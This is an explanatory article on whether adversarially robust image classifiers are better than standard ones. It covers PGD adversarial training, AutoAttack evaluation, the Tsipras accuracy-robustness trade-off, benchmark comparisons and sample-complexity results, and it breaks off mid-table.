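# Are adversarially robust classifiers better than standard ones on every other measure?

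## Robust and standard classifiers, and what it means for one to be better

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list; its answer is the class with the highest score. Most research on robustness uses a few public data sets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (tiny colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). Ordinary training aims only to classify as many new pictures correctly as possible. A model trained that way is a *standard model*, and the share of unaltered test pictures it classifies correctly is its *standard accuracy*.

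Someone with access to a standard model can change an image's pixel values so slightly that a person sees the same picture, but the model's answer changes. The altered picture is called an *adversarial example*. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network that classified 99.2% of MNIST test digits correctly, but a simple attack reduced its accuracy to 6.4%.

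A *robust model* is a classifier that has been trained to stay correct under a stated set of small changes to its input, and that still classifies a good share of test pictures correctly under strong attacks. Robust models take much longer to train than standard ones. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) asked whether they are better in every other way.

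### Threat models and the two risks

The *threat model* is the set of changes the adversary may make, written Δ. It usually contains every change up to a fixed size ε, the *perturbation budget*. Size can be measured by the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any one pixel value, or by the ℓ2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of the whole change. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) tests models with ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 on the CIFAR sets and 4/255 on ImageNet, and with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, so a budget of 8/255 lets the adversary move every value by up to eight steps.

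The two CIFAR-10 threat models overlap, but neither contains the other. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Moving each of them by 8/255, which the ℓ∞ budget allows, makes a change of ℓ2 length 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. The ℓ2 budget, in turn, lets the adversary move a single value by half its range if the others stay the same, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. A claim that a classifier is robust therefore needs to specify which kind of changes it is robust to and how large they can be.

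Researchers have also studied rotations, shifts, smooth deformations and changes of colour, and Tsipras and colleagues think the right choice of Δ depends on the application. But nearly all the evidence on robust models concerns ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes, usually with an attacker who knows the model completely (a "white-box" attacker).

Now let L(θ, x, y) be the loss of a model with weights θ on a picture x whose correct class is y: a number that grows as the model gives the correct class less probability. Standard training looks for weights with a low expected loss over the distribution that the pictures come from. This is the *standard risk*:

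E[ L(θ, x, y) ]

Robust training looks for a low *adversarial risk*, the expected loss after the adversary has picked the worst allowed change δ for each picture:

E[ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

A model's adversarial risk is never below its standard risk, because the adversary may leave the picture unchanged. For the same reason, its *robust accuracy*, the share of test pictures it classifies correctly under every allowed change, never exceeds its standard accuracy. At ε = 0 the two risks are equal. These facts compare two measures of the same model, so they don't determine whether the model with the lowest adversarial risk could also have a lower standard risk than any model standard training produces from the same data.

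### One step of adversarial training

*Adversarial training* minimises the adversarial risk by running an attack inside the training loop. In the version that Mądry and colleagues made standard, one step goes like this:

1. Take a batch of training pictures and move each to a random point inside its allowed set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Move every value by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss, then pull back whatever has left the allowed set. In symbols, x′ ← Π(x′ + α · sign ∇L(θ, x′, y)), where the gradient is taken in x′ and Π is the pulling back.
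3. Do this K times. The procedure is projected gradient descent, or PGD.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, at the attacked pictures, and update the weights as in standard training.

Danskin's theorem justifies the last step. If the loss is smooth and the worst case is found exactly, the gradient there gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the worst-case loss still falls steadily in practice.

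On CIFAR-10 they trained with seven steps of two brightness levels each and a budget of eight. The model classified 87.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly, and 45.8% of pictures after a 20-step attack. Cutting the inner loop to one large step takes less computation, but it failed at large budgets. Networks trained this way learned to handle the narrow family of examples that the one-step attack makes, but they did poorly on unaltered pictures and had no robustness against PGD.

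The inner loop is where the extra computation goes. Each attack step needs a full forward and backward pass through the network, about as much work as a weight update, so K attack steps make training cost roughly K + 1 times as much. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, put the usual slowdown at 3 to 30 times. They also found a cheaper procedure. It trains on the same batch several times in a row, and each backward pass supplies both the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the next attack step. Their CIFAR-10 measurements, with eight repeats per batch in the last row, were these:

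| Training | Minutes | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under a 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 780 | 95.01% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, seven attack steps | 5,418 | 87.25% | 45.84% |
| "Free" adversarial | 785 | 85.96% | 46.82% |

*Fast is better than free* (2020) points out that, even with this saving, the "free" method needed over ten hours for CIFAR-10 and two days for ImageNet, while standard training can take minutes and hours respectively. People who want the highest robust accuracy have used more computation, not less. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues attacked every training picture for ten steps and trained their best model on 300 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. It reached a robust accuracy of 74% after more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They estimate that human-level robustness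 on this small data set would take about 10³⁰ operations with the same methods.

### The question, and the argument for yes

Tsipras and colleagues accepted that robust classifiers take more computation to train and may need more training data. Three of them had just pointed out the possible need for more data in a paper with Ludwig Schmidt and Kunal Talwar. Assuming enough of both, Tsipras and colleagues asked, "Are robust classifiers better than standard ones in every other aspect?"

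There is a decent argument that robust classifiers should be better than standard ones. A photograph of a dog with every pixel value nudged by 3% is still a photograph of a dog. Since the allowed changes do not alter the true class, a good model should ignore them, whether or not anybody ever attacks it. Practitioners already reason this way when they train on flipped and cropped copies of their pictures, which is called data augmentation. The model already gets most random copies right, however. Adversarial training searches for the copy that most confuses the current model, which ought to be the one it can learn most from. According to Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training is popularly seen as the "ultimate" data augmentation, which implies that robust training should raise standard accuracy.

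Each step can fail on its own.

The changes are assumed to preserve the true class, but whether they do depends on ε. The assumption is false for large budgets because, as Mądry and colleagues note, an adversary who may move each pixel value by more than half its range can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. At the usual budgets it is nearly true. Bartoldson and colleagues attacked their best CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 and showed people the pictures that had fooled it. From this small study they estimated that the original label no longer fits about 10% of attacked pictures. A model that keeps the original label on those pictures is wrong by human standards, but the benchmark counts it as correct.

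The claim that a good model should ignore such changes is incomplete, because a change can leave the true class the same and still destroy evidence about it. Suppose that in some data set the pictures of ships are very slightly bluer, in every pixel, than the pictures of trucks. Adding a little blue to a truck does not make it a ship, but a classifier that ignores small shifts in blue loses a clue that was right most of the time. Tsipras and colleagues built a mathematical example on this idea, in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Ignoring these changes also does not make a model see as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) made images on which pairs of robust ImageNet models confidently disagreed. Each model matched people's choices between the two classes only about half the time,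 which is chance.

The pictures that most confuse a network are not necessarily the most helpful ones to train on. Handling worst cases leaves a network less capacity for the pictures it will actually be given, and this hurts smaller networks more. Some of the small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD ended up giving the same answer for every picture, although standard training made the same networks accurate. Experiments that measure standard accuracy with training sets of different sizes test most directly whether the confusing pictures help. Tsipras and colleagues found that the augmentation view held up best when training pictures were scarce and failed on full data sets.

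The argument so far is only about accuracy. Extending it to "every other aspect" takes two more assumptions, roughly that a model which ignores what people ignore will have learned features closer to the ones people use, and that such features are also good for other purposes. Tsipras and colleagues argue for the first. Comparisons of learned features test it, while results on transfer learning (reusing a model as the starting point for a new task), changed data, confidence, class disparities and privacy test how far any benefit extends. These results can favor either kind of classifier, regardless of what happens to standard accuracy.

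### What would count as better

One kind of model is *uniformly preferable* to another if it is at least as good on every measure considered and better on at least one. Robust models have higher robust accuracy by construction, so the question is whether they are at least as good on every other measure. One clearly worse result is enough to show that they are not uniformly preferable. A robust model can fail this demanding standard and still be the right choice for someone who cares about the measures on which it does better.

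The verdict also depends on the threat model, which is easy to overlook. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 published robust models with standard ones. On CIFAR-10, robust models trailed standard models of the same or a similar architecture by an average of 7.6 percentage points for ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, but by 3.5 points for ℓ2 changes of 0.5. Bunzel's explanation is that the ℓ2 budget is the weaker threat. That seems right, so the figures do not show that the gap would be smaller for one norm than for the other at equal difficulty. The size of the budget, ε, matters just as much within a single norm, because robust training is the same as standard training at ε = 0 and a large enough ε leaves nothing to learn. A benefit that appears at a small ε can easily disappear at the ε that a benchmark uses.

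The answer also depends on which measures are on the list. A longer list makes it harder for any model to be better on every measure, and some lists contain near-duplicates that make one advantage look like several. Combining the measures into a single score would hide the fact that a model can be better on some and worse on others. Bunzel declines to combine even two measures, standard and robust accuracy.

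The choice of standard model to compare against may matter most. A *matched comparison* sets a robust model against a standard one with the same architecture, data and training effort. Unmatched comparisons can mislead badly. In Bunzel's figures, robust CIFAR-100 models were on average 29.5 points less accurate than the best standard model on record. The gap was 17.5 points against standard models of the same or a similar architecture, and 14.0 where the architecture matched exactly. Even these matches are loose. Bunzel had to use a related architecture for 94 of the 184 models with a match, and the standard accuracies come from published papers and model collections, whose models were trained with whatever recipe their makers chose. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of 326 public image models on many quality measures, tries to make comparisons fair in a different way. For each design choice,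 it compares only the models available in every variant.

"The same training effort" could mean the same number of weight updates or the same amount of computation. The usual procedure for training a robust model takes several times as much computation per update, so a robust model given the same computation as a standard one gets far fewer updates. Matching the architecture raises a similar problem. Mądry and colleagues found that withstanding strong attacks takes a considerably larger network than classifying ordinary pictures does, so a comparison between two small networks puts the robust one at a disadvantage.

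Robustness is a property of a finished model, and adversarial training is one procedure for producing it. The procedure does not always produce a robust model, as the one-step attempts show. Other methods include *certified defences*, which come with a proof that no allowed change to a given input can alter the model's answer. Almost all the robust models in the literature come from adversarial training, so a difference between them and standard models might be due to the robustness or to some side effect of the training. An experiment that varies both at once cannot separate the two.

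### How researchers establish that a model is robust

Computing robust accuracy exactly means checking every allowed change to every test picture, and for ℓp threat models the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one layer. Researchers instead attack the model and count the pictures it still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because each adversarial example proves that the model is not robust on that picture, and a better attack might find more of them. Certificates give a lower bound, which is usually much looser, but most models have only the upper bound. Occasionally the two bounds are close. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested one MNIST model whose verified robust accuracy was at least 93.32%, and its accuracy under their attacks was 93.96%.

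Many published robust accuracies were too high because they came from weak attacks, which give only an upper bound. Croce and Hein retested 49 models and measured a lower robust accuracy than originally published for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. One CIFAR-10 model fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.9%, and one MNIST model from 64.25% to zero.

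Their test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings, so that nobody can tune them badly:

- PGD on the usual cross-entropy loss, with a step size that starts large and halves whenever progress stalls;
- the same procedure with a different loss, which depends on the gaps between the model's scores relative to one another;
- FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest change that flips the answer;
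- Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's scores and no gradients.

The model succeeds on a picture only if all four attacks fail on it. The second loss is included because an attack using cross-entropy can fail when a model's scores are very large. The model's probability for the correct class then rounds to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, and an attack that follows the gradient can't make progress. One CIFAR-10 model with a standard accuracy of 81.3% kept 79.7% under the first attack, but only 41.2% under the second and 40.2% under all four together.

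RobustBench, a public collection of robust models, grew out of this work. Its founders gathered models from published papers, reran AutoAttack on each one independently, and put the results on leaderboards sorted by data set and threat model. By the time of their paper they had evaluated more than 120 models and offered over 80 for download. To keep the scores trustworthy, they accept only models that have useful gradients, give the same answer every time and run no optimisation while classifying. Croce and colleagues argue that defences that break these rules often just make attacks harder to run, and no standard test evaluates them reliably.

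AutoAttack can also overestimate robust accuracy. Square Attack uses random search, which should not beat attacks that use the gradient, so the software prints a warning if Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the other attacks have finished. Croce and colleagues added the warning after finding a model where this happened. Its makers had reported 52.4%, AutoAttack found 18.5%, and Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one lowered the figure to 7.4%. The maintainers of RobustBench therefore also invite attacks designed against particular models, and they list the lowest figure anyone has obtained. Even the most robust models in the collection are only partly robust. When Bunzel reviewed it in July 2026, the best CIFAR-10 model under ℓ∞ changes had a robust accuracy of 75.3%, and the best ImageNet model had 62.1%, with the maximum change set to half that used for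 CIFAR-10.

Croce and colleagues used their collection to study Tsipras and colleagues' question across many models. They measured performance on shifted data, calibration (whether a model's stated confidence fits its accuracy), detection of unfamiliar inputs, disparities between classes, leakage of training data, smoothness, and how well adversarial examples carry over from one model to another. Most of the analysis covers ℓ∞-robust models on CIFAR-10. Because the models differ in architecture, training recipe and use of extra data, the trends are correlations across the collection and give weaker evidence than a matched pair would.

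## Accuracy on unaltered inputs

Robust models usually classify fewer unaltered pictures correctly than standard models do. Tsipras and colleagues measured the loss by training the same network several times and changing only the budget. Their results for ℓ∞ changes, with robust accuracy at the training budget, were these:

| Training budget | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Standard model under the same attack |
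|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0 | 99.31% | – | – |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.36% | 95.05% | 29.45% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 98.99% | 92.86% | 0.05% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.37% | 89.92% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 0 | 92.20% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 0.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 0.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 0.00% |

On MNIST, the robust model trained with the smallest perturbation budget was as accurate as the standard model. It classified five more of the 10,000 test images correctly, a difference too small to be meaningful. On CIFAR-10, the robust model's accuracy was 2.6 percentage points lower at a budget of 2/255. This gap roughly doubled each time the budget doubled, reaching 12.6 points at 8/255.

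One possible cause of the lower standard accuracy is that adversarial training never shows the network an unaltered image. Tsipras and colleagues tested this by leaving half of each training batch unaltered. With perturbations of up to 8/255, standard accuracy rose to 84.72% but robust accuracy fell to 37.56%, so the change mostly traded robust accuracy for standard accuracy.

Researchers agree that this loss is common. They disagree about whether the data force it or the training methods cause it.

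### A data set on which no classifier can have both

Tsipras and colleagues proved that the data can force it, using an artificial data set with two classes. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

- x₁ equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
- x₂ to x_{d+1} are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

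The many weak features correspond to the slight extra blue in the pictures of ships. If d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. If p is 0.95, a classifier trained for high standard accuracy should rely on the average and mostly ignore x₁.

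An adversary who can change every feature by up to 2η (0.06 here) can subtract 2ηy from each weak feature, which moves its mean from ηy to −ηy. The weak features then have the same distribution as those of an unaltered example from the other class, so their average predicts the right label only 0.1% of the time. A change of 0.06 is far too small to flip x₁, which is always +1 or −1. Tsipras and colleagues call x₁ a *robust feature*. They call the others *non-robust features* because they help to predict the label, but a small change can make them indicate the wrong one.

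A cleverer classifier cannot escape the problem. Suppose p is at least ½ and ε is at least 2η. Then any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most pδ/(1 − p). The proof needs only the attack just described:

1. Call an example *consistent* if x₁ points to the class whose distribution the weak features follow, and *conflicting* if it points to the other class.
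2. In unaltered examples the weak features follow the true class. An example is therefore consistent when x₁ is right, which has probability p, and conflicting with probability 1 − p.
3. In attacked examples the weak features follow the wrong class. An example is now consistent only when x₁ is wrong too, which has probability 1 − p, and conflicting with probability p.
4. Attacked consistent examples have the same distribution as unaltered consistent ones, and likewise for conflicting ones, so the classifier has to treat them alike. Let a be the probability that it contradicts the weak features on a consistent example, and b the probability that it does so on a conflicting one.
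5. On an unaltered example, contradicting the weak features is a mistake. The standard error is therefore pa + (1 − p)b, which is at most δ.
6. On an attacked example, contradicting the weak features gives the right answer. The accuracy under this attack is therefore (1 − p)a + pb.
7. Since p is at least ½, each term in step 6 is at most p/(1 − p) times the matching term in step 5. The accuracy under attack is then at most pδ/(1 − p), and a better attack could only lower it.

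With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy the cap is 95%, which a classifier that looks only at x₁ reaches. For standard accuracies in between, choosing at random between x₁ and the average is close to the best possible. For example, a classifier that uses x₁ one time in five and the average the rest of the time has about 99% standard accuracy and 19% robust accuracy, which is the cap.

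More training examples would not help, because the proof is about the data distribution and holds regardless of how the classifier was found. Robustness may also require extra data, but that is a separate problem.

Linear classifiers illustrate why adversarial training discards the weak features. An ℓ∞ attack lowers the score for the correct class by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A unit of weight on a weak feature adds η to that score on average and subtracts ε under attack, so when ε is at least 2η, the weight lowers the attacked score on average. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for a common type of linear classifier and a slightly larger η, standard training gives over 99% standard accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training puts no weight on the weak features, and both accuracies equal p.

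They found the same pattern in a small task with real images, where a linear classifier had to tell handwritten fives from sevens. The calculation predicts that a pixel is useful to a robust classifier only if its correlation with the label is at least about ε. The standard classifier put weight on weakly correlated pixels, while the robust one gave no weight to pixels below a correlation threshold. Standard training on only a few of the most correlated pixels produced a more robust classifier than adversarial training did. Adding weaker pixels raised its standard accuracy but lowered its robustness. Ilyas and colleagues later attributed the general conflict between accuracy and robustness to features that are predictive but not robust, according to *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026).

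None of this shows that photographs are like the artificial data set. When Tsipras and colleagues first published the theorem in 2018, as *There Is No Free Lunch In Adversarial Robustness*, they asked whether the drop in accuracy was inevitable and answered yes. In the final version, from 2019, they wrote more cautiously that such a trade-off "may exist". The weaker wording fits the proof better, because one example shows that a conflict is possible but not how common it is.

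### Real pictures of different classes are far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that image data do not force the loss. An adversary can make pictures of two classes indistinguishable only if both can reach the same point, which means they start no more than 2ε apart. Yang and colleagues looked for the closest pairs in four data sets, two of which are new here: SVHN, photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with similar classes merged. The smallest ℓ∞ distances between pictures of different classes were these:

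| Data set | Between a test and a training picture | Between two training pictures | Twice the usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.010 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.062 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.062 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.2 |

The measurements exclude a handful of very noisy pictures and duplicates with contradictory labels. All the distances are larger than 2ε, most by a wide margin.

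Yang and colleagues then proved that a classifier can be both accurate and robust if any two possible pictures of different classes are at least 2r apart and the adversary can move a picture by less than r. Their classifier measures the distance from the input to the nearest possible picture of each class and picks the closest class. An attacked picture is still less than r from its own class and more than r from all the others, so the classifier is always right, with or without an attack. Its scores also change slowly as the input changes, a property called *local Lipschitzness*, which they think training should aim for. They trained some networks as a proof of concept that neural networks can implement such classifiers.

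They reply to Tsipras and colleagues that the artificial data set lacks this separation. Its robust feature sometimes indicates the wrong class, and normal distributions are unbounded, so examples of the two classes can be arbitrarily close together. They argue that real images are separated, so the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification.

The reply is weaker than it looks, because it answers a claim about a distribution with a measurement on a sample. If we drew 50,000 examples from the artificial data set with d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, any two would differ in 10,000 independent features, and at least one of those differences would almost certainly be large. The closest pair from different classes would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, while 2ε is only 0.12. This sample would pass the separation test more easily than CIFAR-10 does, but by the theorem, no classifier can be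 both highly accurate and robust on new examples. So we can't use the distances in the table to determine which kind of data photographs are.

Yang and colleagues concede part of this. Their theorem covers every picture a class could contain, but they measured only the pictures in the data sets, so they do not claim that it guarantees perfect accuracy and robustness on new pictures. They still expect both to be high on the test sets, because dangerously close pairs of pictures from different classes are too rare to turn up there. But their ideal classifier is built from every possible picture of each class, including the test pictures. A network has to learn from the training pictures, and a test picture can be far from the training pictures of other classes without being close to those of its own.

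In a small study by Bartoldson and colleagues, people still gave the original label to about 90% of the pictures that had fooled the best CIFAR-10 model. This suggests that a classifier could be far more robust than current ones while staying accurate. However, the attacks were designed to fool a network, and attacks aimed at human vision might fool people more often.

Yang and colleagues' experiments on current training methods support their argument more directly. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of unaltered training pictures correctly, but only 83.51% of test pictures. A standard network of the same design reached 100% and 93.81%. The robust network fit its training pictures almost perfectly, so most of its loss in accuracy came from generalizing worse to new ones. On Restricted ImageNet, where the perturbation budget is very small, the loss was much smaller.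 The most accurate robust network there had a standard accuracy of 92.27%, against 93.47% for the standard network, and classified 79.90% of pictures correctly under a ten-step attack.

If robust networks are less accurate because they generalise poorly, ordinary remedies for poor generalisation should help. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, to three robust training methods. One of these, TRADES, penalises a network for giving different outputs on a picture and its attacked copy. On SVHN, the highest standard accuracy among the robust networks rose from 92.39% to 95.19%, while the standard network with dropout reached 96.66%. One TRADES network gained two points of standard accuracy and eight of robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, however, the best robust network improved only from 85.55% to 86.43%, which was more than seven points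 below the standard network.

The training methods cause at least part of the loss, since changing the method can raise accuracy on both unaltered and adversarial inputs. It is still unknown whether better methods could remove all of the loss, and neither the theorem nor the distances settle this for photographs.

### The gap in published models

Bunzel's comparison of published models shows how large the loss is in practice. The gaps below are in percentage points and are negative when the robust model is less accurate. About half of the matches by architecture are *proxy matches*, which use a related architecture because nobody had published a standard accuracy for the same one.

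| Data set and budget | Robust models | Mean standard accuracy | Mean gap, all matches | Mean gap, exact matches | Most favourable gap, all matches | Most favourable gap, exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | −7.59 | −7.92 | −0.11 | −2.18 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −3.50 | −4.04 | +0.40 | −0.84 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | −17.47 | −13.96 | −6.90 | −6.90 |
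| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | −8.52 | −8.52 | +0.39 | +0.39 |

On unaltered inputs, the average robust model is less accurate than the standard model on every data set, and robust models are more accurate in only two of the most favourable comparisons. I would not put much weight on either exception.

The +0.40 on CIFAR-10 depends on a proxy match, and no robust model there is more accurate than its standard counterpart when the match is exact. Bunzel describes another case, of +0.17, with the same weakness. It compares a robust WideResNet-70-16 with a standard WideResNet-40-8, which has roughly half the depth and width. A standard WideResNet-70-16 would probably be more accurate than the smaller network. The +0.39 on ImageNet comes from an exact match, but Bunzel used ImageNet baselines trained with their original recipes, although improved recipes were available for some. A modern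 robust model may therefore be ahead only because the standard model was trained with an older recipe.

Other problems make the gap look smaller than it is. RobustBench lists four CIFAR-10 models with robust accuracy below 2%, which is too low to count as robust in any useful sense. The −2.18 in the table matches one of them, a ResNet-18 with 90.84% standard accuracy and 1.35% robust accuracy. The −0.11 matches an entry that combines a robust network with a standard one.

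The size of the accuracy gap also depends on the baseline. Bunzel uses 96.0% for a standard WideResNet-28-10, the figure from the original architecture paper, while the standard model of that design on RobustBench has 94.78%. The leaderboard also lists a robust WideResNet-28-10 with 93.69% standard and 63.89% robust accuracy. Its standard accuracy is 2.3 points below the first baseline and 1.1 below the second. Its training data also included ten million synthetic images, so the comparison is not matched even though the architecture is the same.

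Across the collection, the more robust models are also the more accurate ones. In Bunzel's figures, the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞ changes average 93.65% standard accuracy, about six points above the average for all 98, and the ten most robust models on each of the other three lists are also above average. The mean standard accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024. Raising the budget within one training recipe lowers standard accuracy, as the experiments of Tsipras and colleagues show, but better recipes, larger networks and more data have improved both standard and robust accuracy.

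The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's list has 93.6% standard accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. Its standard accuracy is 5.9 points below that of the best standard model on record, but nobody has published the accuracy of its exact architecture under standard training. The robust accuracy, measured with AutoAttack, is too high; RobustBench reports that an attack adapted to the model lowered it to 73.10%. By April 2026 the leaderboard therefore ranked the model second, behind the Bartoldson and colleagues model that it modifies, which has 93.68% standard accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy.

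### Attempts to close the gap

Bunzel's list contains no model published after 2024, and it misses some of the strongest results. On ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reported beating the previous ℓ∞ record for robust accuracy by 11.4 points, with a very large network trained on a web collection of about a billion pictures. On CIFAR-10, the best result comes from Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They replaced the usual convolutional network with a vision transformer, which splits a picture into patches and learns how the patches relate, and trained it with TRADES on real pictures and 50 million synthetic ones. Their largest network improved on the best earlier models they compared it with in both respects:

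| Data set and budget | Earlier model, standard / robust | Vision transformer, standard / robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.27% / 71.07% | 95.76% / 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.54% / 84.97% | 97.00% / 86.06% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.22% / 42.67% | 82.45% / 44.07% |

The 95.76% accuracy is higher than that of the standard WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench. Robust training may still reduce accuracy, because a standard transformer trained for as long on the same synthetic pictures might be more accurate still. Wu and colleagues compare their model with other robust models, not with such a transformer.

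Their tests with a smaller transformer show that some of the usual loss in standard accuracy brings no gain in robustness. In TRADES, β sets the weight of the penalty, and a higher β should lower standard accuracy and raise robust accuracy. Raising it from 2 to 6 lowered standard accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07%, but robust accuracy also fell slightly, from 71.22% to 70.69%. Training three times as long at β = 3 raised standard accuracy from 94.35% to 94.92% and robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.52%.

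Methods that change only the training procedure have gained much less. Wang, Ye and colleagues (*Robust Alignment*, 2026) studied training pictures that a network classifies correctly but that an attack with a tenth of the usual budget can make it misclassify. Weakening the attacks on these pictures during training improved standard accuracy and hardly changed robustness, whereas weakening them on the other pictures ruined robustness. The full method also trains the network to respond smoothly to blends of attacked pictures. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, it raised standard accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69% and robust accuracy from 46.74% to 47.94%. A standard ResNet-18 reaches 93.02% in Bunzel's list, so the method closed less than one point of a ten-point gap. On a WideResNet-28-10, standard accuracy rose by only 0.05 points.

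*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) gets closer to standard accuracy by training on many budgets at once, with extra weight on unaltered pictures. Its WideResNet-28-10 scored 94.19% on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, within a point of the standard model on RobustBench. It scored 88.98% at a budget of 1/255 and 48.27% at 8/255, where the most robust WideResNet-28-10 on the same leaderboard scores 67.73%. Giving unaltered pictures even more weight raised accuracy on them to 94.56% but lowered the score at 8/255 to 46.63%. This trade-off may still suit someone who expects only very small attacks.

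Another approach is to combine a robust network with a standard one. On CIFAR-100, the most robust single network on RobustBench has 75.22% standard and 42.66% robust accuracy. A mixture called MixedNUTS reaches 83.08% and 41.80%, so it gains almost eight points of standard accuracy and loses less than one point of robust accuracy. Choosing at random between the robust network and the best standard CIFAR-100 model on record would be far worse, because reaching 83.08% standard accuracy that way would cut robust accuracy to about 27%. Photographs therefore allow much better compromises than the artificial data set, where choosing at random is already close to the best possible. But even though the mixture includes a standard network, it is still 13 points less accurate than the best standard model on unaltered inputs.

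## How many training examples robustness requires

Tsipras and colleagues assumed that there is enough data to train a robust classifier. Robust and standard models can also be compared by how much training data they need. The *sample complexity* of a learning problem is the number of training examples needed to reach a given error, which can be either standard error (100% minus standard accuracy) or robust error (100% minus robust accuracy). A classifier's robust error is never smaller than its standard error, so reaching a given robust error takes at least as many examples as reaching the same standard error.

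Yang and colleagues trained a robust CIFAR-10 network that did far better on its training images than on new ones, an early hint that it had too little training data.

### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, worked out both sample complexities for a simple artificial data set. It has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each example has d features:

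x = yθ + σg

Here θ is a fixed list of d numbers that the learner does not know, and g is a list of d independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The length of θ is √d, so a typical entry has size 1. The noise level σ is proportional to d^(1/4), so when d is large each feature is mostly noise.

A linear classifier that uses the entries of θ as its weights is both accurate and robust. Unlike in the data set of Tsipras and colleagues, the only difficulty here is estimating θ.

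The obvious estimate is the average of yx over the n training examples, which equals θ plus noise of size σ/√n in each entry. Schmidt and colleagues proved two things about the linear classifier that uses this average as its weights. If σ is a small enough multiple of d^(1/4), a single example very probably gives a standard error of at most 1%. For a robust error of at most 1% under ℓ∞ changes of size ε, a constant times ε²√d examples are enough, for any ε up to ¼. (If ε is below ¼d^(−1/4), one example is enough for robustness as well.)

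A calculation shows where the difference comes from. Suppose that d is 1,000,000, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, σ is 19 and ε is 0.25. After one example, each weight is its correct value plus noise with a standard deviation of 19, so its sign is right only 52% of the time. But when the classifier scores a new example, the random errors in its million weights mostly cancel, while the correct parts add up. The score for the correct class averages 1,000,000 with a standard deviation of about 360,000, so the classifier is right 99.7% of the time.

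An adversary prevents the cancelling, because an ℓ∞ attack lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Each weight counts at its full size, whether it is signal or noise. After one example the average absolute weight is about 15, and the attack lowers the score by 3.8 million. Averaging more examples shrinks the noise, but only in proportion to 1/√n:

| Examples averaged | Noise in each weight | Attack's effect, as a share of the average score | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
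|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.0 | 380% | 99.7% | 0% |
| 4 | 9.5 | 191% | over 99.9% | 0% |
| 9 | 6.3 | 128% | over 99.9% | 1% |
| 16 | 4.8 | 97% | over 99.9% | 63% |
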